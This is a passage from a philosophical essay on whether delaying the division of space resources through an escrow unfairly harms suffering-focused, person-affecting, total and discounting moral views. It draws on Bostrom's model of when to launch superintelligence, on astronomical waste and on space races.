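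Extended to the whole world, the estimate comes to about 0.3% of global output, or roughly $318 billion a year according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Fifty years of payments at this level would cost about 15% of one year's output. If resources from space supported an economy a million times as large as today's, the annual cost would be three billionths of its output. The cost of ending the suffering of farmed animals is harder to estimate because it depends on how people would replace the food.

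Distant galaxies can't pay for food or medicine this year, so relief has to come from wealth that already exists. A share of space would help those suffering now only if its holders could sell it or borrow against it to get money now. Immediate division would give them a share to sell. An escrow that also banned such sales would remove that option, which would be its main drawback for people who put present suffering first.

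### Suffering-focused views and expansion into space

People who give suffering equal weight whenever it occurs have to consider future suffering too. Gloor calls their views downside-focused if, in practice, they mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely. He estimates that this applies to anyone who thinks reducing extreme suffering is around 100 or maybe 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

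Gloor mainly worries that settling space could multiply suffering. He gives a simplified example with a 10% chance that life on Earth continues as it is today and a 10% chance that settlers fill space with suffering and create little or no happiness. On these views, reducing the chance of the bad settlement by one percentage point would do much more good than turning the unchanged Earth into a paradise. If the settlement contained a million times as much suffering as the unchanged Earth, the reduction would do 100,000 times as much good.

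Even a mostly happy expansion could be very bad by these standards. If 1% of a trillion people lived in constant misery, that would be ten billion people, more than are alive today. Gloor suggests that on a strongly suffering-focused view, a paradise confined to Earth may be preferable to one spanning many galaxies, because expansion brings risks. A ban on settlement might therefore look attractive in itself.

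But postponing the expansion prevents very little suffering if everything then goes ahead as planned. If the settlement would last a billion years and end at the same date either way, a 50-year delay would remove only 0.000005% of its suffering. A temporary ban helps mainly by changing what people do after it ends.

Suppose there is a 30% chance today that whoever controls the expansion would take strong precautions against suffering. If waiting raised this chance to 50%, expected suffering would fall by a fifth of the difference in suffering between careless and careful settlement. A drop to 20% would increase expected suffering by a tenth of that difference. The choice therefore depends on whether later decision-makers would care more about suffering than present ones do.

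The case for trusting later people with the decision is the option value argument, which is usually made about human extinction. It holds that people who aren't sure whether the future will be good should keep civilisation going, because their descendants will know more and can always decide to end it, while nobody can reverse extinction. The same reasoning supports deferral, because later people can still settle space after a wait but can't easily undo a settlement.

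In *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, Oswald-Drummond (2023) objects that people in the worst futures would be very unlikely to have the motivation or ability to reflect carefully and coordinate on stopping. If they had both, their world would probably not be so bad. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom he quotes, similarly expect most future suffering to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people today.

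This objection is stronger against the argument about extinction than against an escrow. An escrow, if it held, would stop a reckless group from settling space, whereas survival alone would not. Oswald-Drummond also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's worry that groups who settled space before reflecting together would end up too far apart to coordinate on reducing suffering. A successful ban would prevent that, but it would not ensure that the people who eventually lift it care about suffering.

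A reader commenting on the essay doubts that they would. Even thoughtful people might accept a huge risk of suffering for a huge amount of happiness, might want to punish wrongdoers severely, or might value free will more than preventing harm. If so, orderly reflection could end in a decision that is terrible by suffering-focused standards.

Recent treatment of animals gives some support to this doubt. According to *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, people will slaughter 11 billion more meat chickens, 19 billion more finfish and 230 billion more shrimps in 2033 than in 2023. But Rosado reports that most people who eat eggs have never heard that male chicks are killed, and that most find it unacceptable once they learn of it. More information might therefore make people care more about suffering, though it is much easier to disapprove in a survey than to give up cheap eggs.

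Gloor accepts that option value has some weight. Some risk of suffering would remain even after careful reflection, and later people may discover facts that change which risks matter most. In an online discussion, *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique*, either Brauner or Grosse-Holz gives the example that people may discover that the universe is already full of suffering, which expansion could then relieve.

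For suffering-focused claimants, the rules on other people's shares may matter more than the size of their own. In the running example, the other four views control 80 of the 100 units, and the retained-value formula leaves out how those units are used. Gloor warns against a future that gives every person, including a few sadists, an astronomical quantity of resources to use at will. An equal division among everyone alive, like the one MacAskill imagined, would do this unless it came with restrictions. On suffering-focused views, the best use of a delay might be to negotiate a ban on creating extreme suffering anywhere.

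### When relief costs one unit

Suppose that relieving all present suffering would take 1 of the 100 units, and that holders of the present-suffering view can spend their units as soon as they receive them. If the escrow holds everything for 50 years, they receive 20 units, but by then relief can prevent only 3% of the suffering that the lifelong poor faced at the start, and none of the suffering of the farmed animals. If the pool has grown fourfold, they receive 80 units but can prevent no more of this suffering. The extra resources can't make up for the delay, because 1 unit would have been enough at the start.

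Now suppose that the escrow releases 1 unit at the start. If that unit comes out of the 20 reserved for the present-suffering view, the other views lose nothing. The holders of the present-suffering view may not want the remaining 19 units, since they have already achieved their aim. Dividing those units among the other four views would give each 24.75 units instead of 20. If all five views instead share the loss equally, each has 19.8 units left in the escrow, or 1% less than before. The loss stays at 1% however much the pool grows, so a rule that meets urgent claims first would reduce the shares of patient views very little in this case.

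Time-neutral people with suffering-focused views would have a reason to keep the unit in the escrow if it would grow to 4 units and relieve four times as much suffering later. But if the later pool could already relieve all the suffering anyone can reach, those 4 units would add nothing, while spending 1 unit now would prevent suffering that no later spending can undo. Because relief takes so little compared with the resources of space, these people would probably support the early release too, unless they needed the unit to prevent a much worse expansion.

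If the others refused the release, suffering-focused claimants would lose the chance to prevent up to 50 years of suffering on Earth. That suffering is enormous, but it could be a tiny fraction of what they hope to prevent over the following billion years. Claimants who put present suffering first would lose almost everything they wanted the resources for.

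## Views that count only people who already exist

The existing-people view in the running example gives a claim only to people now alive, whether or not they are suffering. Its holders don't discount, but they lose by waiting because the people they want to help will die in the meantime. On this view, as on most person-affecting views, saving a child's life benefits the child, but creating a happy child benefits nobody, because a person who never exists misses nothing.

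### Who counts

The narrowest version counts only people who are alive when the decision is made. A wider version adds people who will be born soon. The widest counts all present and future people except those whose existence depends on the decision.

The wider versions lose less from delay because they count more of the people alive at the release date. Suppose the population stays constant, ages are spread evenly, and everyone dies at 80. The table shows the number of people alive at the release date whom each version counts, as a percentage of everyone alive at the start.

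| Wait | Only people alive at the start | Also people born in the next 20 years | Everyone who will exist anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 38% | 63% | 100% |
| 80 years | 0% | 25% | 100% |

Holders of the widest version still care about people who die during the wait, but they can weigh benefits to later people against that loss, which holders of the narrow version can't do. Giving the survivors larger shares would make up for the deaths if twice the resources always did a person twice as much good. But space has so many resources that each person would soon have all the health and comfort they could use, and after that the number of survivors matters far more than how much each receives.

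The 100% in the last column depends on how we read "anyway". An escrow over most of the universe would change people's careers, moves and marriages, and therefore which children they have. After a few generations, almost everyone born would be someone who would not have existed without the escrow. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem, and Mogensen discusses it in relation to duties to the far future in *Staking Our Future*. If the widest version counts only particular individuals who would exist either way, it includes hardly anyone born long after the decision, and over a long wait it loses nearly as much as the narrow one. To avoid this, its holders must care about the next generation as a group, whoever turns out to be in it.

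Another wider version of the view still counts only existing people, but includes their wishes as well as their wellbeing. Someone's wish for her grandchildren to flourish, or for humanity to survive, can be fulfilled after she dies, so a share of resources that arrives late keeps its value for such wishes.

### Bostrom's model of how long to wait

The most detailed study of how delay harms existing people is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). It asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and does not discuss how to divide resources. Much of Bostrom's earlier work, including a 2003 paper on delays in settling space, gave great weight to people who might live in the far future, but this paper considers only the interests of people now alive. It also sets aside what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, such as simulated worlds and the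 moral status of digital minds.

Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people either launch now or never launch. If they never do, the average person has about 40 years left, which is a life expectancy at birth of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded. If a launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if

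(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold is much lower if success brings less. If people gain only 20 years, it falls to 33%, or to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

In the next model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. They die at a rate of m0 = 1/40 a year before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk p that a launch kills everyone falls at a continuous rate r. Bostrom's solution can be rearranged into a rule, which is to keep waiting as long as

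p > (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

The numerator is the extra risk of dying from each year of delay. If research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and people should launch once the risk is below 19%. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, they should launch once it is below 69%, because waiting barely lowers the risk. If research cuts it by 50% a year, they should wait until it is about 3%, which doesn't take long. Long waits are best only when the risk starts high and falls slowly.

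The table shows the best delay in several of Bostrom's cases. The last two columns add pure time preference at 3% a year.

| Initial risk | Yearly cut in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
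| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 92.9 years | 44.2 years |

(Bostrom's paper gives 14.3 years for the undiscounted case in the last row. A reader who programmed the model found the error, and Bostrom's own formula gives 31.4.)

Discounting favours waiting when a launch affects only how long people live. A successful launch would mostly add years of life centuries from now, which a discounter hardly values, while a failed launch would take away people's next few decades, which count at nearly full weight. But if life after the launch would be much better, waiting also delays that improvement, so discounting can favour launching sooner.

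Bostrom's results for an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year show both effects. When only longevity counts, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years. When life also becomes twice as good, the same change shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years. But if the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, a higher discount rate lengthens the delay even when life becomes twice as good.

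Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. When Bostrom allows for this kind of caution, the 6.7-year delay in the table becomes 8.4 years, and the launch goes ahead with a 21% chance of killing everyone. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system, so he suggests reaching that point quickly and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years. Similarly, in the earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

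Existing people don't all have the same interest in speed. Those who are old or ill may not live through a delay, and those who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which living much beyond 70 adds little to a life. If that were right, old people would lose much less from a delay. He rejects the view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

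### The dispute over the paper

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's decision to leave future generations for later work. He calls it a deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and, if challenged, answer that he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström also complains that the model measures wellbeing and leaves out most of what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question crazy and wouldn't agree even to 1%. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom never mentions consent in his paper.

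Bostrom answered similar objections when readers discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a real patient gets to decide about the surgery. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance as his overall view, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament" of competing theories. He also said that people can work out how a choice affects various interests without first settling who should make it. He argues in the paper that concern for younger and older family members may roughly cancel out.

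Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, compared the stance to that of a sociopath who would kill other people to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Bostrom is right about governments, but Habryka's argument is stronger because, as he pointed out, people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to whether there are any.

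Even a little concern for future generations changes the results a lot. The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would then wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and would still expect to live about 1,000 years. By Bostrom's formula, the extra wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

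The same reader pointed out that the 97% threshold would also permit killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, since average life expectancy would be the same. Bostrom answered that the threshold only marks where life expectancy stops rising, and that he didn't mean the model to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that people who care about equal outcomes could object even if everyone had the same chance of surviving.

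These are serious objections to deciding humanity's future on a person-affecting view alone, but weaker objections to giving its holders a share of resources. They could spend that share on existing people without risking everyone else's survival.

### How many people would live to see the release

Bostrom's recommended delays don't apply to an escrow. In his model, waiting benefits existing people by reducing their risk of death. An escrow instead gives people time to learn more about ethics, which helps existing people only if the new knowledge leads someone to treat them better while they are still alive. On the narrow view, an escrow therefore has much the same drawbacks as a delayed launch and far less benefit.

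A share released after a 50-year escrow would probably come too late for more than half of the people now alive, and many of those it reached would be old. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 3.1 billion people would die during the escrow. That is only a little over a third of the number alive today, and it includes some people not yet born, but daily deaths will rise as today's young population ages. The median age is a little over 30, so about half of the people now alive would be over 80 by the release date if they lived that long. Bostrom's death rate of 1/40 a year would leave just 29% alive after 50 years, though it exaggerates deaths in the early decades, because it implies more than 500,000 a day at the start.

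How much the survivors could gain depends on what their share of resources can provide. In the simplified population where everyone dies at 80, 38% are still alive after 50 years, with an average of 15 years left, compared with 40 for the original population. If resources can only improve ordinary years of life, O falls to about 14%. If they can provide lives of 1,400 years, someone who receives such a life at 70 instead of 20 loses little, and O stays close to 38%.

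Life extension during the escrow would change these numbers. The table starts from Bostrom's death rate of 1/40 a year.

| Change in the death rate during the escrow | Alive after 50 years |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 29% |
| Falls to 1/1,400 after 25 years | 53% |
| Falls by 90% after 5 years | 79% |
| Falls to 1/1,400 immediately | 96% |

The third case is close to one of Bostrom's own examples, in which ageing slows by 90% within five years. He calculates that a 50-year delay would then carry less risk of death than ten years of waiting at current rates. In one of his more detailed scenarios, with an initial risk of 50% and a 3% discount rate, an immediate fall in the death rate to 1/1,400 lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Also halving the discount rate to 1.5% lengthens it to 14.9 years.

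Several readers thought Bostrom should have estimated how likely such breakthroughs are without superintelligence. He expects any large fall in deaths to come slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it worked, people could keep their claim after death, and an escrow could hold their share until someone revived them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough to be revived, but almost nobody uses them.

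If people lived longer, holders of the narrow view would be much more patient over decades, but not over the timescale of MacAskill's long reflection. Even at a death rate of 1 in 1,400 a year, fewer than one in a thousand people now alive would still be living after 10,000 years.

### Distant galaxies, medicine and income

Locking up distant galaxies would do most existing people little direct harm, because nobody who stays near Earth could ever use them. Nothing travels faster than light, so even with perfect technology, a person on Earth with 40 years left could receive material only from places within 20 light-years. Someone with 1,400 years left could receive it from up to 700 light-years away, but the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. Such technology would let people travel to some of these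 places within a normal lifespan, because travellers near the speed of light age much more slowly than people on Earth. A lock would harm anyone who wanted such a one-way trip. Everyone else would mainly lose the chance to sell their claims to someone more patient.

Locking up medicine would be far worse. Suppose a treatment could safely lower everyone's death rate to 1/1,400 a year. With Bostrom's figures, releasing it today would give people an average of 1,400 more years. Releasing it after 50 years would give today's population an average of about 430, because most of them would die before then.

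Early release would also have to reach most people. One LessWrong reader asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy across the whole population would then rise by about four hours.

Income is less urgent than a treatment that prevents death, but people can't enjoy it after they die. If a fund opens in year 50, someone who dies in year 40 gets nothing from it, when they would otherwise have received an extra $1,000 a year for 40 years. The fund could pay their children instead, which might satisfy someone who wanted to provide for a family. On the narrow view, though, children born after the decision don't count, so paying them doesn't make up for the loss.

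## Views that want happy lives created early

Holders of the total view and the early-lives view want to create new happy lives, unlike holders of the existing-people view. Holders of the early-lives view also want these lives to begin soon, so their view stands to lose much from a 50-year wait. The total view does not, although space has room for so many happy lives that even a short wait seems to prevent a staggering number of them.

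### Counting the lives that delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) gives the best-known estimate of what is lost by settling space later. Stars shine whether or not anyone uses their light, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives. Bostrom counted only the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way, and assumed there were about 10^13 of them.

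For his main figure, he assumed the new people would be digital minds. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. Each star could therefore power 10^25 minds at once, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer for each second.

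Bostrom also gave a much lower figure that doesn't require digital people. If an average star could support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10^13 lives. He declined to rely on a higher estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, about 10^46 lives a century, because it assumed that people could use all the supercluster's wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

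Both of Bostrom's figures measure a loss of value only if the new lives would be worth living, if a life counts as much when many others exist, and if its value doesn't depend on when it is lived. He thought the loss would still be enormous under somewhat weaker versions of the last two conditions. On the lower figure, a 50-year delay would mean 5 × 10^22 fewer lives, about six trillion times the number of people alive today.

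Starting to settle the supercluster a second later would push the whole process back by a second, and the lives lost are the ones that would have fitted into one more second at full size. These numbers are therefore not a forecast of what would happen as soon as a ban on settlement ended. The Sun already supports more than 8 billion people, close to the 10 billion that Bostrom allowed for each star. Most of the supercluster's stars are millions of light-years away, and filling it would take tens of millions of years.

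### Why the total view can still wait

Bostrom advised utilitarians to put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, but the delays that people can realistically influence last only years or decades. If a settlement would last a billion years, 1% of its value equals the value of 10 million years of its existence. Bostrom therefore calculated that reducing existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

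A 50-year escrow would remove 5 parts in 100 million of the happiness in a billion-year settlement, and the same fraction of its suffering. A time-neutral total view with 20 units would therefore lose the equivalent of a millionth of a unit.

On the total view, 5 × 10^22 missing lives are the same loss no matter how many other lives exist. The proportion lost still matters because most of what people could gain by waiting also grows with the size of the future. If 50 years of reflection improved a billion-year settlement by 0.1%, the gain would be 20,000 times the loss.

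The absolute number would matter more to someone who compared the views' losses by counting lives. By that measure, the total view would lose vastly more than the existing-people view, which would lose the about three billion people who would die during the escrow. Measured by the share of value retained, the existing-people view would lose more, because the total view would keep more than 99.9999% of what it could have had.

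The proportional loss from waiting shrinks as the future gets longer. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2021 working paper, gives several possible lengths for that future. Humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species, the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and ordinary stars will keep forming for trillions of years. If humanity were certain to end in 200,000 years, a 50-year wait would take up 0.025% of its future, and MacAskill's 10,000-year reflection would take up 5%. If humanity had a trillion years left, the 10,000-year reflection would take up one part in 100 million.

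These figures are based on a fixed end date, so time spent waiting is lost for good. But a civilisation might last until it runs out of matter and energy. If none of its resources were lost during the wait, waiting would be no worse on the total view, because the same number of people could live later.

### Resources that keep and resources that waste

Starlight that isn't captured is lost. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so in 50 years it gives off about 5 billionths of its light. But most of the energy a star could provide stays in its matter. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its life. A civilisation that could turn all the matter into energy would therefore lose only about 3 trillionths of the star's available energy by leaving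 its light unused for 50 years.

Nobody knows how to do this, but *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) describes one partial method. Matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, which is about 80 times what a star releases. But even if later people could use only starlight, they would lose very little in 50 years.

Galaxies also pass out of reach as space expands. Because the expansion is accelerating, a signal sent from Earth today at the speed of light can reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light-years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. Each year about three of them pass out of reach, and the region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume. A 50-year wait would therefore put about 150 galaxies out of reach, or one part in 100 million of the region.

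The table compares this loss with the loss from a fixed end date. Ord gives the galaxy figures for waits of a million years or more, and the figures for the two shorter waits are calculated from his yearly rate.

| Wait | Reachable galaxies lost | Loss to a settlement that must end in a billion years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 years | 0.000001% | 0.000005% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.001% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.1% |
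| 100 million years | 2% | 10% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 100% |

The percentages for galaxies are nearly the same for any spacecraft faster than 2% of the speed of light. After about 150 billion years, people could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together.

Christiano (2013) offers a rough check on such numbers in *Astronomical waste*, a blog post with the same title as Bostrom's paper. The universe is more than 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if its resources were now disappearing much faster than one part in 10 billion a year. Ord's rate for galaxies is about twice that. Ord warns that his figures depend on the standard account of dark energy, the unknown form of energy behind the accelerating expansion of the universe. If that account is wrong, there might be no limit to the galaxies people could reach, or the expansion might eventually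 tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving much less time to wait.

Some resources might even become more useful. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature, and space will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years. Sandberg and his co-authors argue that a civilisation that waited could therefore do up to 10^30 times as much computing with the same energy. That would raise O enormously for a view that values digital minds.

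In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that most of this gain is illusory. Instead of releasing waste heat into empty space, a computer can transfer the disorder to any matter that hasn't yet reached equilibrium, and it can do so now without giving up later computation. They conclude that until a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up, it gains nothing by waiting. The cooling of space gives it another reason to take control early.

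If they are right, delaying control of resources is worse than delaying their use. A ban on leaving the solar system would delay both. An escrow would lose fewer galaxies if it let neutral custodians travel to distant ones and look after them without using them. This would save at most one part in 100 million over 50 years, but could save up to 2% over 100 million years.

The galaxies that move out of reach over time don't matter on every view. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) explains that a civilisation concerned only with its home galaxy would gain nothing by expanding beyond a certain distance. If each settlement has value of its own, the farthest galaxies matter as much as the nearest. People who would be content with the Local Group could wait billions of years without losing any galaxies they wanted.

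### Total views that discount, and views that want an early start

A total view loses much more if it also discounts. At 2% a year, it keeps 37% of its share after a 50-year delay, as would any other view with that rate. Discounting also overturns Bostrom's comparison between safety and speed. If success is otherwise almost certain, someone who discounts at 2% should accept a delay of only about six months to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. To accept Bostrom's 10 million years, they would need a rate below about one ten-millionth of a percent a year.

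Discounting also changes which resources are worth having. The essay *Rationalists don’t care about the future* models the Milky Way as a disc of 100 billion stars, densest at the centre. Suppose settlers start at the centre, travel at nearly the speed of light, and get the same value from each star from the moment they arrive. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the whole galaxy is worth only as much as about 600,000 stars available today. Half of this value comes from stars they reach in the first 85 years. A permanent ban on going more than 350 light-years from the centre would remove less than 1% of the value, while a 50-year ban on all settlement would remove 63%.

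People might also want happy lives to begin early without discounting at all. Philosophers have written little about this preference, and how much its holders lose depends on why they have it:

- Some might want civilisation to have the longest possible history. They would lose 50 years out of perhaps a billion, which is hardly more than nothing.
- Others might want new people to share a world with those now alive, so that the generations can know one another. In the simplified population used for the existing-people view, only 38% of today's people would be there to meet anyone born at the end of a 50-year escrow.
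- Others might want as many happy lives as possible to begin within the next century. If their share could support new lives at a steady rate, they would lose half of its value after 50 years and all of it after 100.

A larger pool could make up for some of these losses. If it grew fourfold in 50 years, people with the 100-year deadline would get twice as many new lives as they would without the escrow. After the deadline, no amount of growth would help. Their choice of date is hard to defend, since a happy life that begins in year 101 seems just as good as one that begins in year 99. The wish for generations to meet is easier to defend because it concerns a relationship between people, and the date matters only because people die.

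Views can also lose if they depend on something that decays quickly. The physical losses described above would matter little within 50 years, so the best examples are on Earth. Suppose someone wants happy lives within small traditional cultures, and half of these cultures disappear every 25 years. Only a quarter would be left at the end of a 50-year escrow. More resources could help the surviving cultures grow but might not bring back the others.

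### Rival settlers and broken agreements

The calculations so far assume that nobody else takes the resources during the wait. Rivals could come from other planets or from Earth, and the two kinds would affect how much is lost through delay very differently.

The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues modelled alien civilisations that expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy. Their paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), argues that such civilisations would explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history, because later species would have found it already full. According to Durham University's *Scientists model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021), the model implies that our descendants would meet such aliens in about a billion years.

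Suppose, ignoring the expansion of space, that one such civilisation is 2 billion light-years away and that both sides set out now at nearly the speed of light. They would meet halfway after about a billion years. If humans left 50 years late, the border would be 25 light-years closer to Earth. With rivals at that distance on every side, humans would lose about 7.5 parts in 100 million of the volume they could have settled. The loss would reach 1% only if the rivals started within 15,000 light-years of Earth, well inside the Milky Way.

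Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any expanding civilisation astronomers could plausibly detect would limit humanity's expansion to some extent. But unless that civilisation was very close, delaying humanity's expansion by 50 years would make little difference to where the border between the two ended up.

Human rivals are a much bigger problem because they would all start from the same place. Sandberg (2018) assumes in *Space races* that settlers can keep whatever they claim, since they could destroy the resources before an invader took them. If one group broke an escrow at the start while everyone else waited 50 years, and all the groups travelled at the same speed, the rule-breakers would arrive first everywhere and the groups that kept the agreement could lose everything.

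Better technology could help those who waited to catch up. If the first group travels at speed v1, and a second group leaves d years later at a higher speed v2, the second group arrives first at any distance L for which

L × (1/v1 − 1/v2) > d

Here L is in light-years and speeds are fractions of the speed of light. If the first group travels at 0.90 and the later group leaves 50 years afterward at 0.91, the later group arrives first at everything more than about 4,100 light-years away. This would give it nearly all the reachable galaxies, but only if the first group never launched faster probes.

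The first group would have a good chance of doing so, because it could use the resources it had already seized. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group travelling at 83% of the speed of light takes 240 years to reach a star 200 light-years away. A rival limited to 55% would take 361 years, but it could arrive after 214 if it first gathered energy from nearby stars to launch faster probes. A reader discussing *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubted that such advantages would last, arguing that radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets would make it hard for anyone to dominate the solar system permanently.

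On a time-neutral total view, even a small chance of a broken agreement matters more than the wait itself. If an escrow adds a 1% chance that rule-breakers take everything, the views that would be shut out lose 1% of their expected share. That is 200,000 times the loss from delaying a billion-year settlement by 50 years. Only the added risk counts, because people might also fight over the resources without an escrow.

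A scramble could waste resources as well as move them into the wrong hands. Hanson argued in a 1998 paper that competition would shape how settlers behave at the frontier. Sandberg takes him to mean that they would use more and more of what they found for further expansion. Sandberg thinks fast long-distance travel would use only a small part of the available resources. But he warns that settlers who lose contact can no longer enforce rules on one another, so starting without good rules could still waste an enormous amount.

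Waiting could also make extinction more likely. Ord points out that a civilisation spread across many planets and stars would be harder to destroy than one confined to a single planet. If early settlement would have removed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a 50-year ban on settlement would reduce the expected value of the future, as measured by the total view, by about 5%. That is roughly a million times the loss from the delay alone.

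## Whether losing by delay is unfair

A 50-year escrow would cost patient views almost nothing and impatient views much of what their shares are worth. Holders of impatient views could call this unfair even if every view received the same number of units on the same day. None of the philosophers cited below discusses an escrow, but their work helps to test the complaint, which runs as follows:

1. Each view should receive a share in proportion to its standing. This could mean the credence it deserves or the number of people who hold it.
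2. The right measure of a share is what it is worth to the view, by the view's own standards.
3. Deferral predictably lowers that worth for some views and not for others.
4. Whoever runs the escrow therefore owes the losing views an adjustment, such as a larger share or an earlier one.

The calculations in earlier sections support the claim about predictable losses. The other steps are harder to defend.

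### Who has a claim

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, divides its money among several "worldviews" instead of backing only the one it finds most likely. One reason it gives is a thought experiment in which people with different values negotiate before any of them knows how much money they will control. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more than the others should also fund the others' favourite causes. In the organisation's rough example, ten times as much money does only twice as much good, so the rich party gives up at most half of what it could have achieved, and the others gain a great deal.

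This is a reason to give every plausible view some resources, but Open Philanthropy doesn't derive fixed shares from it. The argument also relies on steeply diminishing returns. Sharing would sacrifice much more value under a total view on which twice the resources can always create twice as many happy lives.

A further difficulty is that nobody can wrong a view, only the people who hold it or the people it aims to help. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) point out in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that justice, unlike general beneficence, is owed to someone. Some people who hold a view may have no claim at all. Dworkin (1981) argues in *What Is Equality?* that a racist shouldn't receive extra money to make up for living in an equal society, and Patten denies in *Liberal Neutrality* that the state has any reason to be neutral towards people who want to stop others from living as they choose.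 These arguments would exclude sadists, but not people who hold any of the five views in the running example.

### Expensive tastes

Some people need champagne to be as happy as others are with beer. If justice meant making everyone equally well off by their own standards, champagne drinkers would receive more money than beer drinkers. Dworkin thinks this is unfair, and that people should instead get equal resources and make the best of them. A value system that is hard to satisfy once allocation is deferred may be like an expensive taste, in which case its holders would have no claim to extra resources on Dworkin's view.

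Another of Dworkin's examples is closer to a moral view. Charles cares intensely that no species should die out, and his community builds a dam that will wipe out the snail darter, a small fish. Only a vast payment, which he could spend on lobbying for other species, would make up for his disappointment. Dworkin thinks equality doesn't require this payment, but that Charles should have an equal vote and a chance to argue his case. Officials should perhaps also count his disappointment, or even let him win once in a long series of such decisions.

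Suppose the pool in the running example stays at 100 units for 50 years, and the managers of the escrow then try to leave every view with the same fraction of what it could have had at the start. Each unit keeps all of its value for the time-neutral view, 37% for the discounting view, 38% for the existing-people view, 50% for an early-lives view with a 100-year deadline, and 3% for the present-suffering view. If value were proportional to resources, the managers would have to give 80 units to the present-suffering view, and every view would end up with 12% of what it could have had. The 80 units would still do little good by the present-suffering view's standards.

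Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, replies that people should bear the cost of an expensive taste only if they are responsible for it. In one example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul can't help disliking fishing, so Cohen would subsidise his photography. Cohen adds that people with expensive tastes in music don't usually regret the taste itself, only that it happens to cost so much.

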